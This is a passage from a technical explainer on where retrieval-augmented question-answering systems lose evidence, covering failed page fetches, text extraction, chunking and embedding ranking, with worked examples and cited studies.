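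### Why another breakdown blames the parser

A second analysis of Wikipedia questions, *PIXELRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), has quite different results for the extractor. It compares a text system with one that retrieves and reads screenshots of pages. The paper uses 1,000 SimpleQA questions and sorts the text system's failures into parser loss, rank loss and reader loss, where "parser" means the extractor. The comparison below gives shares of wrong answers for both studies, with those for Hua and colleagues calculated from the table above.

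| Share of wrong answers (%) | Hua and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction or chunking; "parser loss" | 13 | 36.6 |
| Search and ranking; "rank loss" | 54 | 55.2 |
| Reader | 33 | 8.2 |

Both attribute just over half of the failures to search and ranking. Their estimates for the extractor and the reader differ by a factor of three or four, largely because they define the boundaries between the steps differently.

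Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 try to answer each question from each of the first 100 text chunks and each of the first 100 screenshots, rather than searching the extracted text for the missing words. A second model graded the attempts. If none of the 100 text chunks led to a correct answer, they recorded parser loss. If a useful chunk ranked below the top three, they recorded rank loss.

The extractor did sometimes destroy the evidence. For a question about how many shots on target Inter had in the 2010 Champions League final, it reduced the table of match statistics to empty separators, so no text chunk could contain the answer, while the screenshot system ranked an image of the table first. However, a chunk with perfect text would also have counted as parser loss if it ranked 101st. Hua and colleagues instead counted such cases as search failures in their trace, where the evidence for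 362 questions was in the index word for word but outside the first 100 candidates.

When Wang and colleagues applied the same three categories to the screenshot system, which has no parser, they still classed 4 to 8 per cent of its failures as parser loss, depending on where on the page the evidence was. Those can only be failures of search. Among text failures on questions with evidence in a paragraph, they classed 29 per cent as parser loss, although the other study found that extraction loses only about 1 per cent of paragraph fragments. The two samples differ, and a question can have evidence in more than one place, but many of these paragraphs were probably in the index but search missed them.

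The paper's count of questions by type of failure is also a paired comparison. It covers only the questions on which the screenshot system had useful evidence in its top three and the text system did not, of which 67 were parser loss and 91 were rank loss. These counts therefore measure what text loses relative to screenshots. They exclude 55 questions on which only the text system had the evidence and 99 on which neither system did.

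The share of lost answers attributed to ranking depends on the systems tested as well as on how the losses are defined. The text system in *PIXELRAG* passes on the top three results of one embedding search, with no reranker. Hua and colleagues later added a reranker to the same text index, and accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 68.3 to 80.1 per cent. A standard component could therefore recover much of what counted as rank loss. Another part of the rank loss came from infoboxes that outranked the paragraphs containing the answer.

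Reader loss is the hardest category to interpret, because damage from an earlier step may not show up until the model reads the text. One question was who received an honourable mention for the 1996 Morgan Prize, an award for undergraduate mathematicians. The reader's input included the right list, but extraction had flattened its headings and entries into one level of dashes, and the model gave the name for 1995. Wang and colleagues counted this as reader loss, although a clean version of the list might have prevented the error.

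People and programs often disagree about which step is at fault, even when they use the same definitions. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) labelled 377 wrong answers by hand with the earliest step that had gone wrong, and their labels matched those of an automatic classifier for 57.8 per cent of the answers. Of the 161 errors that people attributed to retrieval, the classifier attributed 40 to the model that wrote the answer. The classifier checked for errors by that model first, and asked only whether enough of the relevant chunks had reached it, so it could mistake a retrieval error for a reading error when the answer depended on the one missing chunk.

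Imperfect error labels can still help decide which steps to fix. On one set of documents from finance, law and medicine, the classifier attributed 239 of 832 errors to chunking, 262 to retrieval and 59 to reranking. After the researchers changed how they cut the text and passed more chunks to the model, the total fell to 534 errors, with 88 from chunking, 130 from retrieval and 28 from reranking. Errors attributed to the answering model hardly changed, from 272 to 288, but their share of the total rose from a third to more than half. Counts are therefore safer than percentages for comparing two versions of a system.

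The same classifier found no chunking errors on a second set of questions, whose creators had cut the source text by hand into self-contained paragraphs. Curation can remove a type of error before anyone asks a question, so a test on such passages cannot show how often that error occurs in other text.

### From Wikipedia to the open web

Both Wikipedia studies began with a ready-made offline copy of the encyclopedia from August 2025, so no page fetch could fail, and every article had the same layout and kind of markup. Their percentages therefore leave out answers that a live system may lose because fetches fail or because layouts and markup vary between pages.

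Hua and Xiao ran 1,430 addresses from live search results through a commercial service that loads pages in a browser, and got usable clean text from at most 75 per cent. *Needle in the Web* (2025) reports that three open-source search agents frequently received empty responses or error messages when they requested a full page. Wang and colleagues also tested their method on news articles, but left out *Forbes* and *Variety* because those sites' bot defences prevented reliable capture.

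When only one page can answer a question, the success rates of the fetch and the later steps multiply. If the fetch succeeds three times in four, and the rest of the system delivers the evidence 72 per cent of the time, as it did on Wikipedia, the evidence reaches the reader in about 54 per cent of cases. This figure is rough, because many questions can be answered from several pages and the later steps may work less well on messier pages. Hua and colleagues say their method does not yet handle three features of the open web: tables used for layout, text that appears only after scripts have run, and noisier markup.

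However, tables and infoboxes are unusually common on Wikipedia, and one of the three question sets targets them. A news site that is mostly paragraphs might lose less in extraction than the 7.6 per cent in the trace, provided the extractor identifies the article correctly, while a shop or timetable site might lose more. Builders can use the Wikipedia figures as a guide to what to look for, but they need to trace their own pages before deciding what to fix.

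The small size of the reader models doesn't affect the delivery rates, because the steps before the reader's input don't depend on the reader. Accuracy also changed little with larger open models. Replacing a small reader with Gemma 4 31B, which is eight times its size, raised the Wikipedia system's score by 1.3 points. In *PIXELRAG* the text system scored 71.6 per cent on SimpleQA with a model of 4 billion parameters and 71.0 per cent with one of 397 billion. A frontier model would probably know more of the missing answers from training, so it would be more accurate on questions whose evidence did not reach it, and each loss would appear to lower accuracy less.

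On the open web, a failed fetch can also be hard to recognise. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, includes examples of failures in search previews, page access, ranking and the format of tool output. Some leave an explicit error, such as code 403 when a server refuses access, while others look like faulty reasoning by the model. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) is about silent fetch failures. A site may return a consent screen with code 200, which marks a successful request, and the extractor, chunker and ranker can then all work correctly on a page that never contained the answer. A trace of a live system should therefore begin by comparing the saved HTML with the page a person sees in a browser.

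## Fetching pages and extracting their text

A program that requests a web page often gets something other than what a person sees in a browser. A system can detect a failure that leaves no text at all, but a failure that leaves fluent text unrelated to the question is much harder to notice.

### What comes back from a request

Many sites restrict automated visitors because they use bandwidth, copy content and don't view advertisements. A site can list the programs it does not want in a file called robots.txt, but programs can ignore it. Stricter sites therefore check whether each request comes from a data centre, whether it carries the details that a real browser sends, and whether the visitor can run a script. A visitor that fails gets an error code or a captcha, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs.

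When a consent screen or paywall blocks a page, a simple fetching program doesn't click "Accept" or log in as a person could, so it saves the blocking screen instead of the page.

Pages that scripts assemble in the browser fail for a different reason. Many sites would now build the pool page like this:

```html
<body>
  <div id="root"></div>
  <script src="/app.js"></script>
</body>
```

A browser runs the script, which requests the opening hours from the council's server and writes them into the empty `div`. A program that downloads only the HTML gets the four lines above, and the extractor returns nothing. On some sites the HTML does contain the hours, in a block of data for the scripts, but most extractors delete scripts before they look for content.

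Each failure looks different further down the pipeline:

| Cause | What the server usually sends | What the extractor passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Refused request | Error code 403 or 429, short error page | "Access denied", or nothing |
| Captcha | Error code or 200 (success), a browser check | A sentence about proving you are human |
| Consent screen | Code 200, a notice about cookies | Several fluent paragraphs about privacy |
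| Paywall | Code 200, the start of the article | Genuine text that stops early |
| Content loaded by scripts | Code 200, an almost empty page | Nothing, or "Please enable JavaScript" |

Checking the error code and the length of the text catches most refusals and empty pages, but consent screens and paywalls pass both checks. A better test is to compare the fetched text with the search engine's preview, which comes from the search engine's own copy of the page. If the preview gives a pool's Saturday hours and the fetched text does not, the fetch probably failed. This test sometimes raises a false alarm because the page has changed since the search engine copied it.

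Loading each page in a real browser solves the script problem but takes longer. Wang and colleagues estimated that capturing all seven million English Wikipedia articles in live browsers would take about 30 days, mainly because each page's files have to be downloaded. They downloaded the files in advance instead, and their whole pipeline, including the search index, then took about two days. A system that answers from the live web can't download the files in advance.

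### How often fetching fails

*Needle in the Web* tested three open-source agents on finding a particular live page from three vague statements about its content. Search-R1 and DeepResearcher downloaded pages with ordinary Python libraries, while CognitiveKernel-Pro controlled a real browser. All three often failed to get the full page, even from prominent sites such as CNN and arXiv, so using a browser was not enough to prevent the problem.

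The benchmark is good evidence that fetching often fails, but it doesn't show clearly how much these failures hurt the agents' scores. Search-R1 found the right page for 30.8 per cent of the questions and DeepResearcher for 32.9 per cent, while three commercial systems with their own search tools scored between 30.2 and 33.2 per cent. CognitiveKernel-Pro scored only 12.4 per cent, but the researchers attribute this largely to its searching pages for the exact words of the question, which never appeared there. An agent can also name the right page from its search preview without reading it.

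Firecrawl, a commercial service, fetched the benchmark's source articles but left in advertisements and other unwanted content. Removing it required a separate script for each website, so the benchmark was limited to seven sites.

*Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* includes a direct test of stronger fetching. Lyu and colleagues' standard system downloaded each page without a browser and extracted its text with Resiliparse, a fast rule-based tool. They replaced this step with Crawl4AI, a free program, and then with Jina's paid reader service. Both load pages in a browser and return Markdown. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

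| Fetching and extraction | MMLU Pro | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 39.8 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Plain download, Resiliparse | 42.8 | 51.6 | 31.9 |
| Crawl4AI | 41.9 | 46.7 | 33.7 |
| Jina | 43.4 | 48.6 | 32.4 |

No method scored best on every benchmark. Crawl4AI led by eight questions out of 448 on GPQA but trailed by about 34 out of 700 on MATH, a gap that is less likely to be due to chance. The browser-based tools may have handled formulas worse.

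The test also left little room for a better tool to help, because the same separate program processed the PDFs in every condition, and on MMLU Pro the PDFs alone had raised the score by 2.6 points, compared with 1.2 for the web pages alone. The researchers suspect that sites with bot detection, such as the study-card site Quizlet, blocked all three tools from so many pages that the quality of the text hardly mattered. They note that some services can get past such protections, but raise ethical concerns about using data without permission.

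Lyu and colleagues discarded any text fetched with either browser-based tool if it contained words such as "captcha" or "cloudflare" (the company Cloudflare makes software that screens visitors for many sites). This removes most pages that only ask visitors to prove they are human, but also any real article about captchas.

Blocking can also change what a study measures. Without the blocked sites *Forbes* and *Variety*, Wang and colleagues could test on only 6,632 of the 26,888 questions in their news benchmark. Their score for news pages therefore covers only sites that a program could read.

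A system is more robust when several pages contain the same fact. If three fetches in four succeed, the upper limit in Hua and Xiao's test, a system can reach a fact that is on two pages 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.25²), provided the failures are independent. Failures are often correlated, however, because sites of the same kind tend to use the same defences. The council's pool page has no second copy, so a system can't fall back on another page if that fetch fails.

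### How rule-based extractors decide

Once the HTML has arrived, a rule-based extractor deletes scripts and styles, divides the rest into blocks, and keeps or drops each block according to simple measurements. Two of the most common are:

text density = characters of visible text ÷ number of opening tags

link density = characters of text inside links ÷ characters of visible text

Paragraphs have many characters per tag and few links. Menus have few characters per tag and consist almost entirely of links. For the pool page in its original form, with the menu, cookie notice and timetable all in the HTML, the measurements are:

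| Block | Characters | Opening tags | Text density | Link density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | 18 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Cookie notice | 55 | 4 | 13.8 | 0 |
| Heading | 16 | 1 | 16.0 | 0 |
| Paragraph | 92 | 1 | 92.0 | 0 |
| Timetable | 74 | 17 | 4.4 | 0 |

Link density easily identifies a menu. Text density is less reliable because a table of short values, like a menu, has many tags and little text. By that measure, a cookie notice looks more like an article than a timetable does.

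Extractors therefore also use the names that developers give to parts of a page. The class `cookie-banner` identifies the cookie notice, but a rule that keeps anything with "main" in its name could keep the notice because its id is `cc-main`.

*Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compares three rule-based tools that developers have used to prepare training data for language models. jusText measures the length of each block, its link density and its share of stopwords, which are common words such as "the" and "to". Trafilatura combines rules for many kinds of content, including lists and tables, and can fall back on jusText. Resiliparse uses simple rules about tags and names and runs very fast.

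Stopwords are a good way to detect prose but a poor way to detect data. About 40 per cent of the words in the pool's paragraph are stopwords, but the timetable's only stopword is the "to" in "Monday to Friday". In Li and colleagues' samples, jusText generally removed tables and often dropped blocks of code. Trafilatura converted tables to Markdown but sometimes lost the contents of cells. Resiliparse separated cells with spaces and sometimes ran columns together.

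Merged table cells cause errors even when extraction keeps every word. Wang and colleagues show a table of football awards in which one cell spans two rows. After extraction, the text no longer showed who had been Manager of the Month in December. To measure how common the problem is, Hua and colleagues took 2.9 million table rows from Wikipedia and matched each cell to the first header row by its position in the HTML. For 32.5 per cent of the rows, this gave at least one cell the wrong header or lost a header.

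### Precision, recall and the missing timetable

Two measures describe how well an extractor has separated content from boilerplate:

precision = content kept ÷ all text kept

recall = content kept ÷ all content on the page

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one score, F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

The pool page has 182 characters of content (the heading, paragraph and timetable) and 73 of boilerplate (the menu and cookie notice). Suppose an extractor keeps every block whose text density reaches some minimum. Raising the minimum has these effects:

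| Minimum text density | Blocks removed | Precision | Recall | F1 | Closing time kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 | Yes |
| 3 | Menu | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.87 | Yes |
| 10 | Menu, timetable | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.63 | No |
| 15 | Menu, timetable, cookie notice | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.74 | No |

At its strictest setting, the extractor keeps only content but drops the closing time. The remaining text says that last entry is 45 minutes before closing, which isn't enough for the model to work out the time. With no filter, the text includes a menu and a cookie notice the model doesn't need, but it also includes the 18:00 closing time, so the model can work out that last entry is at 17:15.

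A builder should therefore look at recall separately, and on the parts of the page that questions are likely to be about. F1 counts a lost character of the timetable and an extra character of the menu as roughly equal errors. For question answering, losing timetable text is much worse, because a later step can rank the menu low or ignore it but can't restore the timetable unless the system has kept the HTML.

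A company building a training set from billions of pages can lose a good page without much harm because it has many others, and it benefits from a filter that removes junk. Most popular extractors have also had to work for this purpose, so their default settings may not suit questions about a single page.

### Language models as extractors

A language model can recognise a cookie notice by its meaning, whatever the developer named it. It can extract a page's text by labelling the page's blocks or by writing out a clean version.

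Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Dripper*, trained a small model of 0.6 billion parameters to label blocks. Their program works in four steps:

1. It removes scripts, styles, page headers and side panels, and every attribute except `class` and `id`.
2. It groups what remains into numbered blocks, keeping each table or list whole, and sets aside a second copy with the detailed structure intact.
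3. The model reads the simplified copy and outputs "main" or "other" for each block number. At every step the program allows only tokens that continue a valid list of labels, a technique called constrained decoding.
4. The program copies the blocks marked "main" from the detailed copy and converts them to Markdown.

The model never writes any of the page's text, so it cannot invent a closing time. It can still mislabel the timetable as "other", and it cannot restore anything the program removed in the first step.

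Labelling is also much cheaper than rewriting. Liu and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations as

cost ≈ 4Ld(N² + MN + M²/2) + 24Ld²(N + M)

where N is the number of input tokens, M the number of output tokens, L the number of layers in the model (28) and d its width (1,024). The N² term makes long pages very expensive. Simplifying the HTML cut the average input from 44,591 tokens to 6,961, and writing labels instead of Markdown cut the average output from 2,345 tokens to 401. With these averages, the formula gives about 273 trillion operations for rewriting the raw page and 11 trillion for labelling the simplified one. Averaged page by page, the labelling cost was 4.4 per cent of the rewriting cost.

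The system processed 3.08 pages a second on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Li and colleagues tested only rule-based extractors for web-scale data because these don't need such hardware.

ReaderLM-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Jina, generates Markdown directly from HTML. This lets it repair a broken table or put a list into the right order. But it has to read the full page and write every word of the result. Because it generates text, it can also repeat itself, leave tags in the output or add things that were not on the page.

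Invented text is difficult to catch later. If the converter invents a Saturday closing time of 19:00, the table looks as tidy as a correct one, and nothing in it signals the error to the ranker or the reader. Checking that every number and name in the output also appears in the HTML takes little compute and catches many inventions, but it misses a real time that the converter has moved to the wrong day.

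Liu and colleagues tested the extractors on WebMainBench, their own set of 7,809 pages with hand-marked content, and on WCEB, a collection of older test sets. The scores are F1, calculated from the sequences of five tokens that the extracted text shares with the reference:

| Extractor | Method | WebMainBench, all pages | WebMainBench, pages with tables | WCEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dripper | Model labels blocks | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
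| Trafilatura | Rules | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Resiliparse | Rules | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| html2text | Converts the page with little filtering | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| jusText | Rules | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| ReaderLM-v2 | Model writes Markdown | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

Dripper leads Trafilatura by 24 points on WebMainBench but by only 3 on WCEB. Some of the larger lead may come from WebMainBench's newer and more varied pages, and some from the same team having defined "main content" for both the benchmark and the model's training. On pages with tables, html2text beats all three rule-based extractors, although it makes little attempt to remove boilerplate. This may be because removing tables can do more harm than leaving menus in, as the pool example suggests.

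ReaderLM-v2 scored so low that poor content selection is unlikely to be the only cause. Any change in wording or punctuation also lowers the score, since one altered token breaks the five sequences that contain it, and Liu and colleagues were testing a competitor's model. The result is still evidence against using such a model where exact wording matters.

An extractor with a high average score can still drop what a question needs. Hua and colleagues tried Liu and colleagues' system, released as MinerU-HTML, on the 449 Wikipedia questions whose evidence the original extractor or the chunking had lost. It recovered the evidence for 275 of them. Of the 156 table cells it still missed, 97 were in infoboxes, the panels of short facts beside an article, which the model had labelled as boilerplate. The rules for marking WebMainBench favoured substance over metadata, and infoboxes are easy to mistake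 for metadata.

Hua and colleagues estimated that processing all of Wikipedia this way would take about 80 days on one A100. At Liu and colleagues' speed it would take about 27 days, so speed depends heavily on the pages and the set-up. At either speed, a live system that reads ten pages per question would need a few more seconds of processor time for each question.

### An infobox with a list in one cell

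In the *Willy Wonka & the Chocolate Factory* example, the film's infobox has one row for the director and one for the producers. In simplified form, the HTML is:

```html
<tr><th>Directed by</th><td>Mel Stuart</td></tr>
<tr><th>Produced by</th><td><ul>
  <li>Stan Margulies</li>
  <li>David L. Wolper</li>
</ul></td></tr>
```

Hua and colleagues used Trafilatura, which turned the relevant rows into this:

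```
| Directed by | Mel Stuart |
| Produced by |
| Starring | |
| Cinematography | Arthur Ibbetson |
```

Extraction kept the names of the director and the cinematographer because their cells held plain text, but it dropped the contents of the producers' cell, which held a list. The "Starring" row is probably empty for the same reason, since a film usually lists several actors. The reader wrongly answered Mel Stuart, the name just above the emptied row.

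No page-level score would reveal this, because the two names total only 29 characters. If the article's text is 30,000 characters long, losing them lowers recall by about a tenth of a percentage point. A more useful test counts the table rows that have a label but no value after extraction, and checks whether the same cells are empty in the HTML.

The lost names are still in the HTML, so a system that saves the HTML can extract the row again once it has the question. When Hua and colleagues did this, the reader named both producers.

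### The effect on answers

Wang and colleagues measured how the choice of extractor affects answer accuracy. They built two text indexes of Wikipedia, one with Trafilatura and one with mwparserfromhell, a tool made for Wikipedia. They kept the chunk size, embedding model, search method and reader the same. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the system answered 71.6 per cent correctly with Trafilatura and 60.7 per cent with mwparserfromhell, a gap of 10.9 points. With another small reader, the gap was 10.6 points.

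The size of the gap depends on where in the article the answer is. Many questions have evidence in more than one place, so the rows overlap:

| Place of the evidence | Questions | mwparserfromhell (%) | Trafilatura (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 282 | 48.2 | 66.7 | 18.5 |
| List | 290 | 62.8 | 76.9 | 14.1 |
| Infobox | 503 | 65.2 | 78.7 | 13.5 |
| Paragraph | 571 | 64.1 | 71.5 | 7.4 |

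Both systems found the right article about equally often, with it among the top three results for 77.4 per cent of the questions with Trafilatura and 74.2 per cent with mwparserfromhell. The contents of those results differed more. For questions with evidence in a table, the top three included a usable piece of the table 23.8 per cent of the time with Trafilatura and 5.0 per cent with mwparserfromhell.

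The gaps are smaller on other question sets. Trafilatura led by 6.6 points on NQ-Tables and 1.7 on Natural Questions. On two sets that include questions about images, mwparserfromhell led by 0.6 and 1.9 points, or 2 questions out of 300 and 14 out of 749. Extraction matters most when the answer is an obscure fact that the model cannot recall from training, and when that fact is in a table or list.

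In this experiment, mwparserfromhell works on wikitext, the markup in which editors write Wikipedia articles, while Trafilatura works on HTML. Wikitext lacks much of an infobox's layout, because a template adds it when the site builds the page. The 10.9-point gap is therefore between two ways of obtaining Wikipedia's text, and may be larger than the gap between two good extractors on an ordinary web page. Wang and colleagues also cite *Reusing Pretraining Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, a 2025 paper by Alex Fang and others, as evidence that the choice of parser affects RAG elsewhere.

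These results seem consistent with the small gains from better extraction in the trace of Hua and colleagues' system, because that system already used Trafilatura, the better of the two extractors. A poor extractor can lower scores by ten points, but improving a decent one may help very little until the ranker can also find the recovered text.

It is also unclear which extractor is best. Before choosing Trafilatura, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade seven ways of obtaining text from 50 Wikipedia pages. Trafilatura scored 6.40 out of 10 and Resiliparse 6.34, a negligible difference. The highest score on tables alone was 4.38. Jina's reader came last with 2.30, although it had the best score on MMLU Pro in Lyu and colleagues' test. Its completeness score of 1.84 suggests that many of its outputs were nearly empty, which is more likely to result from failed fetches than from bad formatting.

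Li and colleagues found an even larger effect on questions about tables, but their evidence is indirect. They selected web pages with data tables, extracted the text with each of the three tools, and used the output as a fifth of the training data for 7-billion-parameter models. They tested the models on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables. The model trained on Resiliparse's output scored 11.9 per cent, against 3.7 with Trafilatura and 1.6 with jusText. A model trained on twice as much ordinary web text, without the table pages, scored 1.1 per cent.

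The extractor in that experiment affected only what the models learned in training. During the test, every model received the same intact tables, in seven formats. A model that has already learned to interpret tables might handle Resiliparse's run-together columns well or badly. The scores are also very low, and the researchers did not have the computing budget to repeat the larger training runs and see how much the results vary. The result is a reason to test extractors on tables, but it does not show that Resiliparse will lead to better answers in a RAG system.

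Wang and colleagues cite the same paper for the claim that a single extractor may discard over 40 per cent of the recoverable text on the web. The figure appears to come from the paper's count of training data. After quality filtering, text from Resiliparse alone came to 386 billion tokens, and the combined pages from all three extractors, with a looser filter for two of them, came to 662 billion. Resiliparse's share is therefore 58 per cent of the total. Most of the other 42 per cent consists of whole pages that passed the filter only in another tool's version, or only under the looser filter, so the figure does not mean that Resiliparse cut 42 per cent of the text from each page.

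In the initial comparison, 61 per cent of the surviving pages passed the filter with only one of the three extractors, so the same page can pass or fail depending on the tool. A live system that rejects pages after extraction may have the same problem. Running a second extractor on every page that the first one leaves nearly empty is a precaution that takes little compute.

The choice of extractor probably explains little of the gap between Google Search and the CompactDS collection, because Lyu and colleagues extracted the live pages with Resiliparse, which had also produced part of the collection's web text.

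## Dividing pages into chunks and ranking them

Extraction often leaves part of a footer, a privacy notice or a list of other articles in the text, and the system cuts it into chunks along with the content. This leftover text lowers the rank of the chunk that holds the answer, even when the search engine has found the right page. Ranking also fails on clean text. In the Wikipedia trace, the evidence for 16.5 per cent of questions was in the index but did not reach the reader.

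### How unrelated text weakens a vector

A chunk has only one vector, however many subjects it covers. The search step compares that vector with the question's by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose a chunk from the pool page holds the opening hours followed by a privacy notice. Taken alone, the hours have a similarity of 0.8 to the question about last entry, and the notice has 0.1. Assume also that the vectors of the two parts are at right angles, and that the chunk's vector is their average, weighted by each part's share of the text. If w is the share of the relevant part, then

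similarity = (0.8w + 0.1(1 − w)) ÷ √(w² + (1 − w)²)

The square root is the length of the averaged vector, which cosine similarity divides by. With no notice, the similarity is 0.80. At a relevant share of 68 per cent it is 0.576 ÷ 0.752, or about 0.77, so a little leftover text barely lowers it. At 24 per cent it is 0.268 ÷ 0.797, or about 0.34. A clean page of general advice for swimmers, with a similarity of 0.5, would then rank above the page that holds the answer. In this example, the advice page ranks higher once the relevant share falls below about 38 per cent.

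Real embeddings only approximate this calculation, because the model processes the whole chunk at once and does not average separate parts. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, tested how good the approximation is. They first proved that if a vector is the plain average of k sentence vectors, its average distance from those sentences (1 minus the similarity) is

1 − √(1 − D(k − 1)/k)

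where D is the average distance between pairs of sentences. For ten sentences at right angles to one another, D is 1, and the averaged vector has a similarity of only 0.32 to each sentence. For ten sentences on one subject, with D at 0.2, the figure is 0.91.

They then joined ten sentences from scientific papers into one text, embedded it in the normal way, and compared the result with the ten separate vectors. The rank correlation between D and the distance was 0.88, so real models follow the pattern closely, though not necessarily the exact numbers. Their other experiments suggest that changes of subject do more damage than length does.

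A vector for a long text can therefore miss a short answer even when the text fits easily into the model's input, as *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) also argues. In *SkillRep* (2026), a study of searching instruction documents for AI agents, deleting the words that a request shared with the best-matching section lowered that section's similarity to the request by 0.050, but the whole document's by only 0.007.

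### Padding passages with text from other pages

Dinzinger, Caspari and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Embedding Models on Noisy Input Texts*, ran the experiment closest to the calculation. They took 41,371 short passages from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search questions and web text, and padded each with text from other web pages. Related padding came from pages on a similar subject, and unrelated padding from random pages. They added clean passages to bring the collection to 200,000 documents, then searched it with six embedding models.

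Their measure, nDCG@10, is higher when the right document ranks higher among the first ten results. When a question has one right document, at rank r, the score is 1 ÷ log₂(r + 1). First place scores 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29, and anything lower scores 0. The table gives the average as a percentage for BGE small, a model with 33 million parameters. Each range covers three positions of the passage (start, middle and end).

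| Relevant share of the text | Similarity in the calculation | nDCG@10, unrelated padding | nDCG@10, related padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 77.7 | 77.7 |
| 68% | 0.77 | 59.7 to 70.7 | 77.0 to 78.5 |
| 24% | 0.34 | 7.9 to 33.9 | 61.8 to 74.9 |
| 14% | 0.23 | 2.3 to 25.0 | 60.7 to 75.5 |

With unrelated padding, the score collapses at a 24 per cent share, as expected from the calculation. It also falls noticeably at 68 per cent, where the calculated loss is almost zero, probably because several other passages in a large collection score nearly as high as the right one. Related padding does much less harm because its vector points in roughly the same direction. If the padding had a similarity of 0.5 to both the question and the relevant part, the chunk's similarity to the question would still be 0.63 at a 24 per cent share.

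Unrelated text also lowered the scores of larger models. GTE Qwen2 7B, which has more than 200 times as many parameters, fell from 83.0 to at most 37.4 when unrelated text made up 86 per cent of the document.

The position of the passage also mattered, but its effect varied by model. Arctic M scored 54.2 at a 24 per cent share when the passage came first, 13.1 when it was in the middle and 18.6 when it came last. GTE Qwen2 1.5B did best with the passage at the end, scoring 33.2 there and 6.2 at the start in documents of 4,000 tokens. Dinzinger and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models encode position. Another possible cause is that the GTE models take their vector from the final token. At 500 tokens with unrelated padding, five of the six models did worst with the passage in the middle, which is where a web page's content usually sits, between a menu and a footer.

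Benchmarks can hide the weakness of models that mainly represent the start of a text. *SAGE* (2026) reports that in BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for research agents, the first 512 tokens of a document contain the answer to 86.5 per cent of the questions, so such models have an advantage.

The padded passages competed mostly with clean ones, so the results describe a collection where extraction failed on the relevant page but worked on most of the others. If every page contains leftover text, the competing passages are weakened too, and the loss should be smaller.

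### Text repeated across a site

Shared boilerplate also makes the pages of one site look alike. If two chunks from the council's site, one about a pool and one about job vacancies, each have 24 per cent content and the same 76 per cent of menu and footer, the same calculation gives them a similarity of 0.91, although their content has nothing in common. If the text on Marlow Road's hours alone has a similarity of 0.8 to the query, and the text on another council pool's hours 0.7, adding the boilerplate leaves their order unchanged but shrinks the gap from 0.10 to 0.03, so a small quirk of the embedding model could reverse the order.

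Direct evidence for this on web pages is limited, but a similar problem occurs with contracts. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) reports that search often returned chunks from the wrong document. The legal experts in the study suspected this happened because non-disclosure agreements share standard wording and differ only in a few details.

Leftover text can also make copies of one article look different, and a system that does not recognise copies can fill all three of the reader's places with that article. Fröbe, Hagen and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection*, compared 186,819 pairs of web pages that declare the same main address and so should carry the same content. With all page text included, about 16 per cent of the pairs matched exactly. After extraction with the tool Boilerpipe, 55 per cent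 did, but another 26 per cent no longer shared a single eight-word sequence. When the researchers checked such cases by hand, they found that the extractor had often picked the wrong part of a page.

### Infoboxes that outrank the answer

A chunk that contains the answer can also rank below another chunk from the same page. In their comparison of text with screenshots, Wang and colleagues asked on what day Salvador Dalí's mother died. Their text system ranked the infobox from Dalí's article first, with a similarity of 0.662. The infobox contains his name, his dates and the word "Died", but does not mention his mother. A chunk about the death of his wife, Gala, ranked second, and a list of references ranked third. The paragraph with the answer, 6 February 1921, ranked twelfth, too low to reach the reader model.

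The researchers call this infobox displacement. They found it in 44 per cent of the 91 questions they counted as rank loss. In the worst example they give, the answering paragraph ranked 66th. The infobox briefly lists an article's main names and facts, so it resembles almost any factual question about the subject. The sentence about Dalí's mother takes up perhaps 15 tokens of a chunk of up to 1,024, most of which is about other events in his youth.

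Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, isolated the preferences that probably cause this. They wrote pairs of texts that differed in one respect and checked which one an embedding model scored higher. The models favoured short texts, texts with the relevant sentence at the start, texts that repeated the subject's name, and names spelled exactly as in the question. When a text without the answer combined these traits, the models chose the text with the answer less than 10 per cent of the time. For a question about who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, they scored a text that only repeated the title higher than one that named Ubisoft among sentences about a Nigerian town. The models they tested are several years old, but the infobox results come from a 2026 embedding model.

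Wang and colleagues overstate their screenshot system's resistance to displacement when they call it immune. The system still ranked the article's first chunk at the top for 67.1 per cent of questions, compared with 75.9 per cent for text. That ranking was right for many questions, because the infobox contained the answer.

### Rows without their headers

Most systems start a new chunk after a fixed number of tokens, even in the middle of a table. This can separate a row from its column labels, which makes the row harder to find as well as harder to read. If a chunk begins with "Saturday, 08:00, 18:00" and contains neither "Closes" nor the pool's name, there is little for word matching or embeddings to connect with a question about when the pool closes.

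Many systems overlap their windows so that each chunk repeats the end of the one before. This protects a sentence at the boundary but not a table, because an overlap of 25 tokens repeats only one or two rows, and the labels may be hundreds of tokens further up. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani, 2026) found that overlap had no measurable benefit on Natural Questions and made the index larger.

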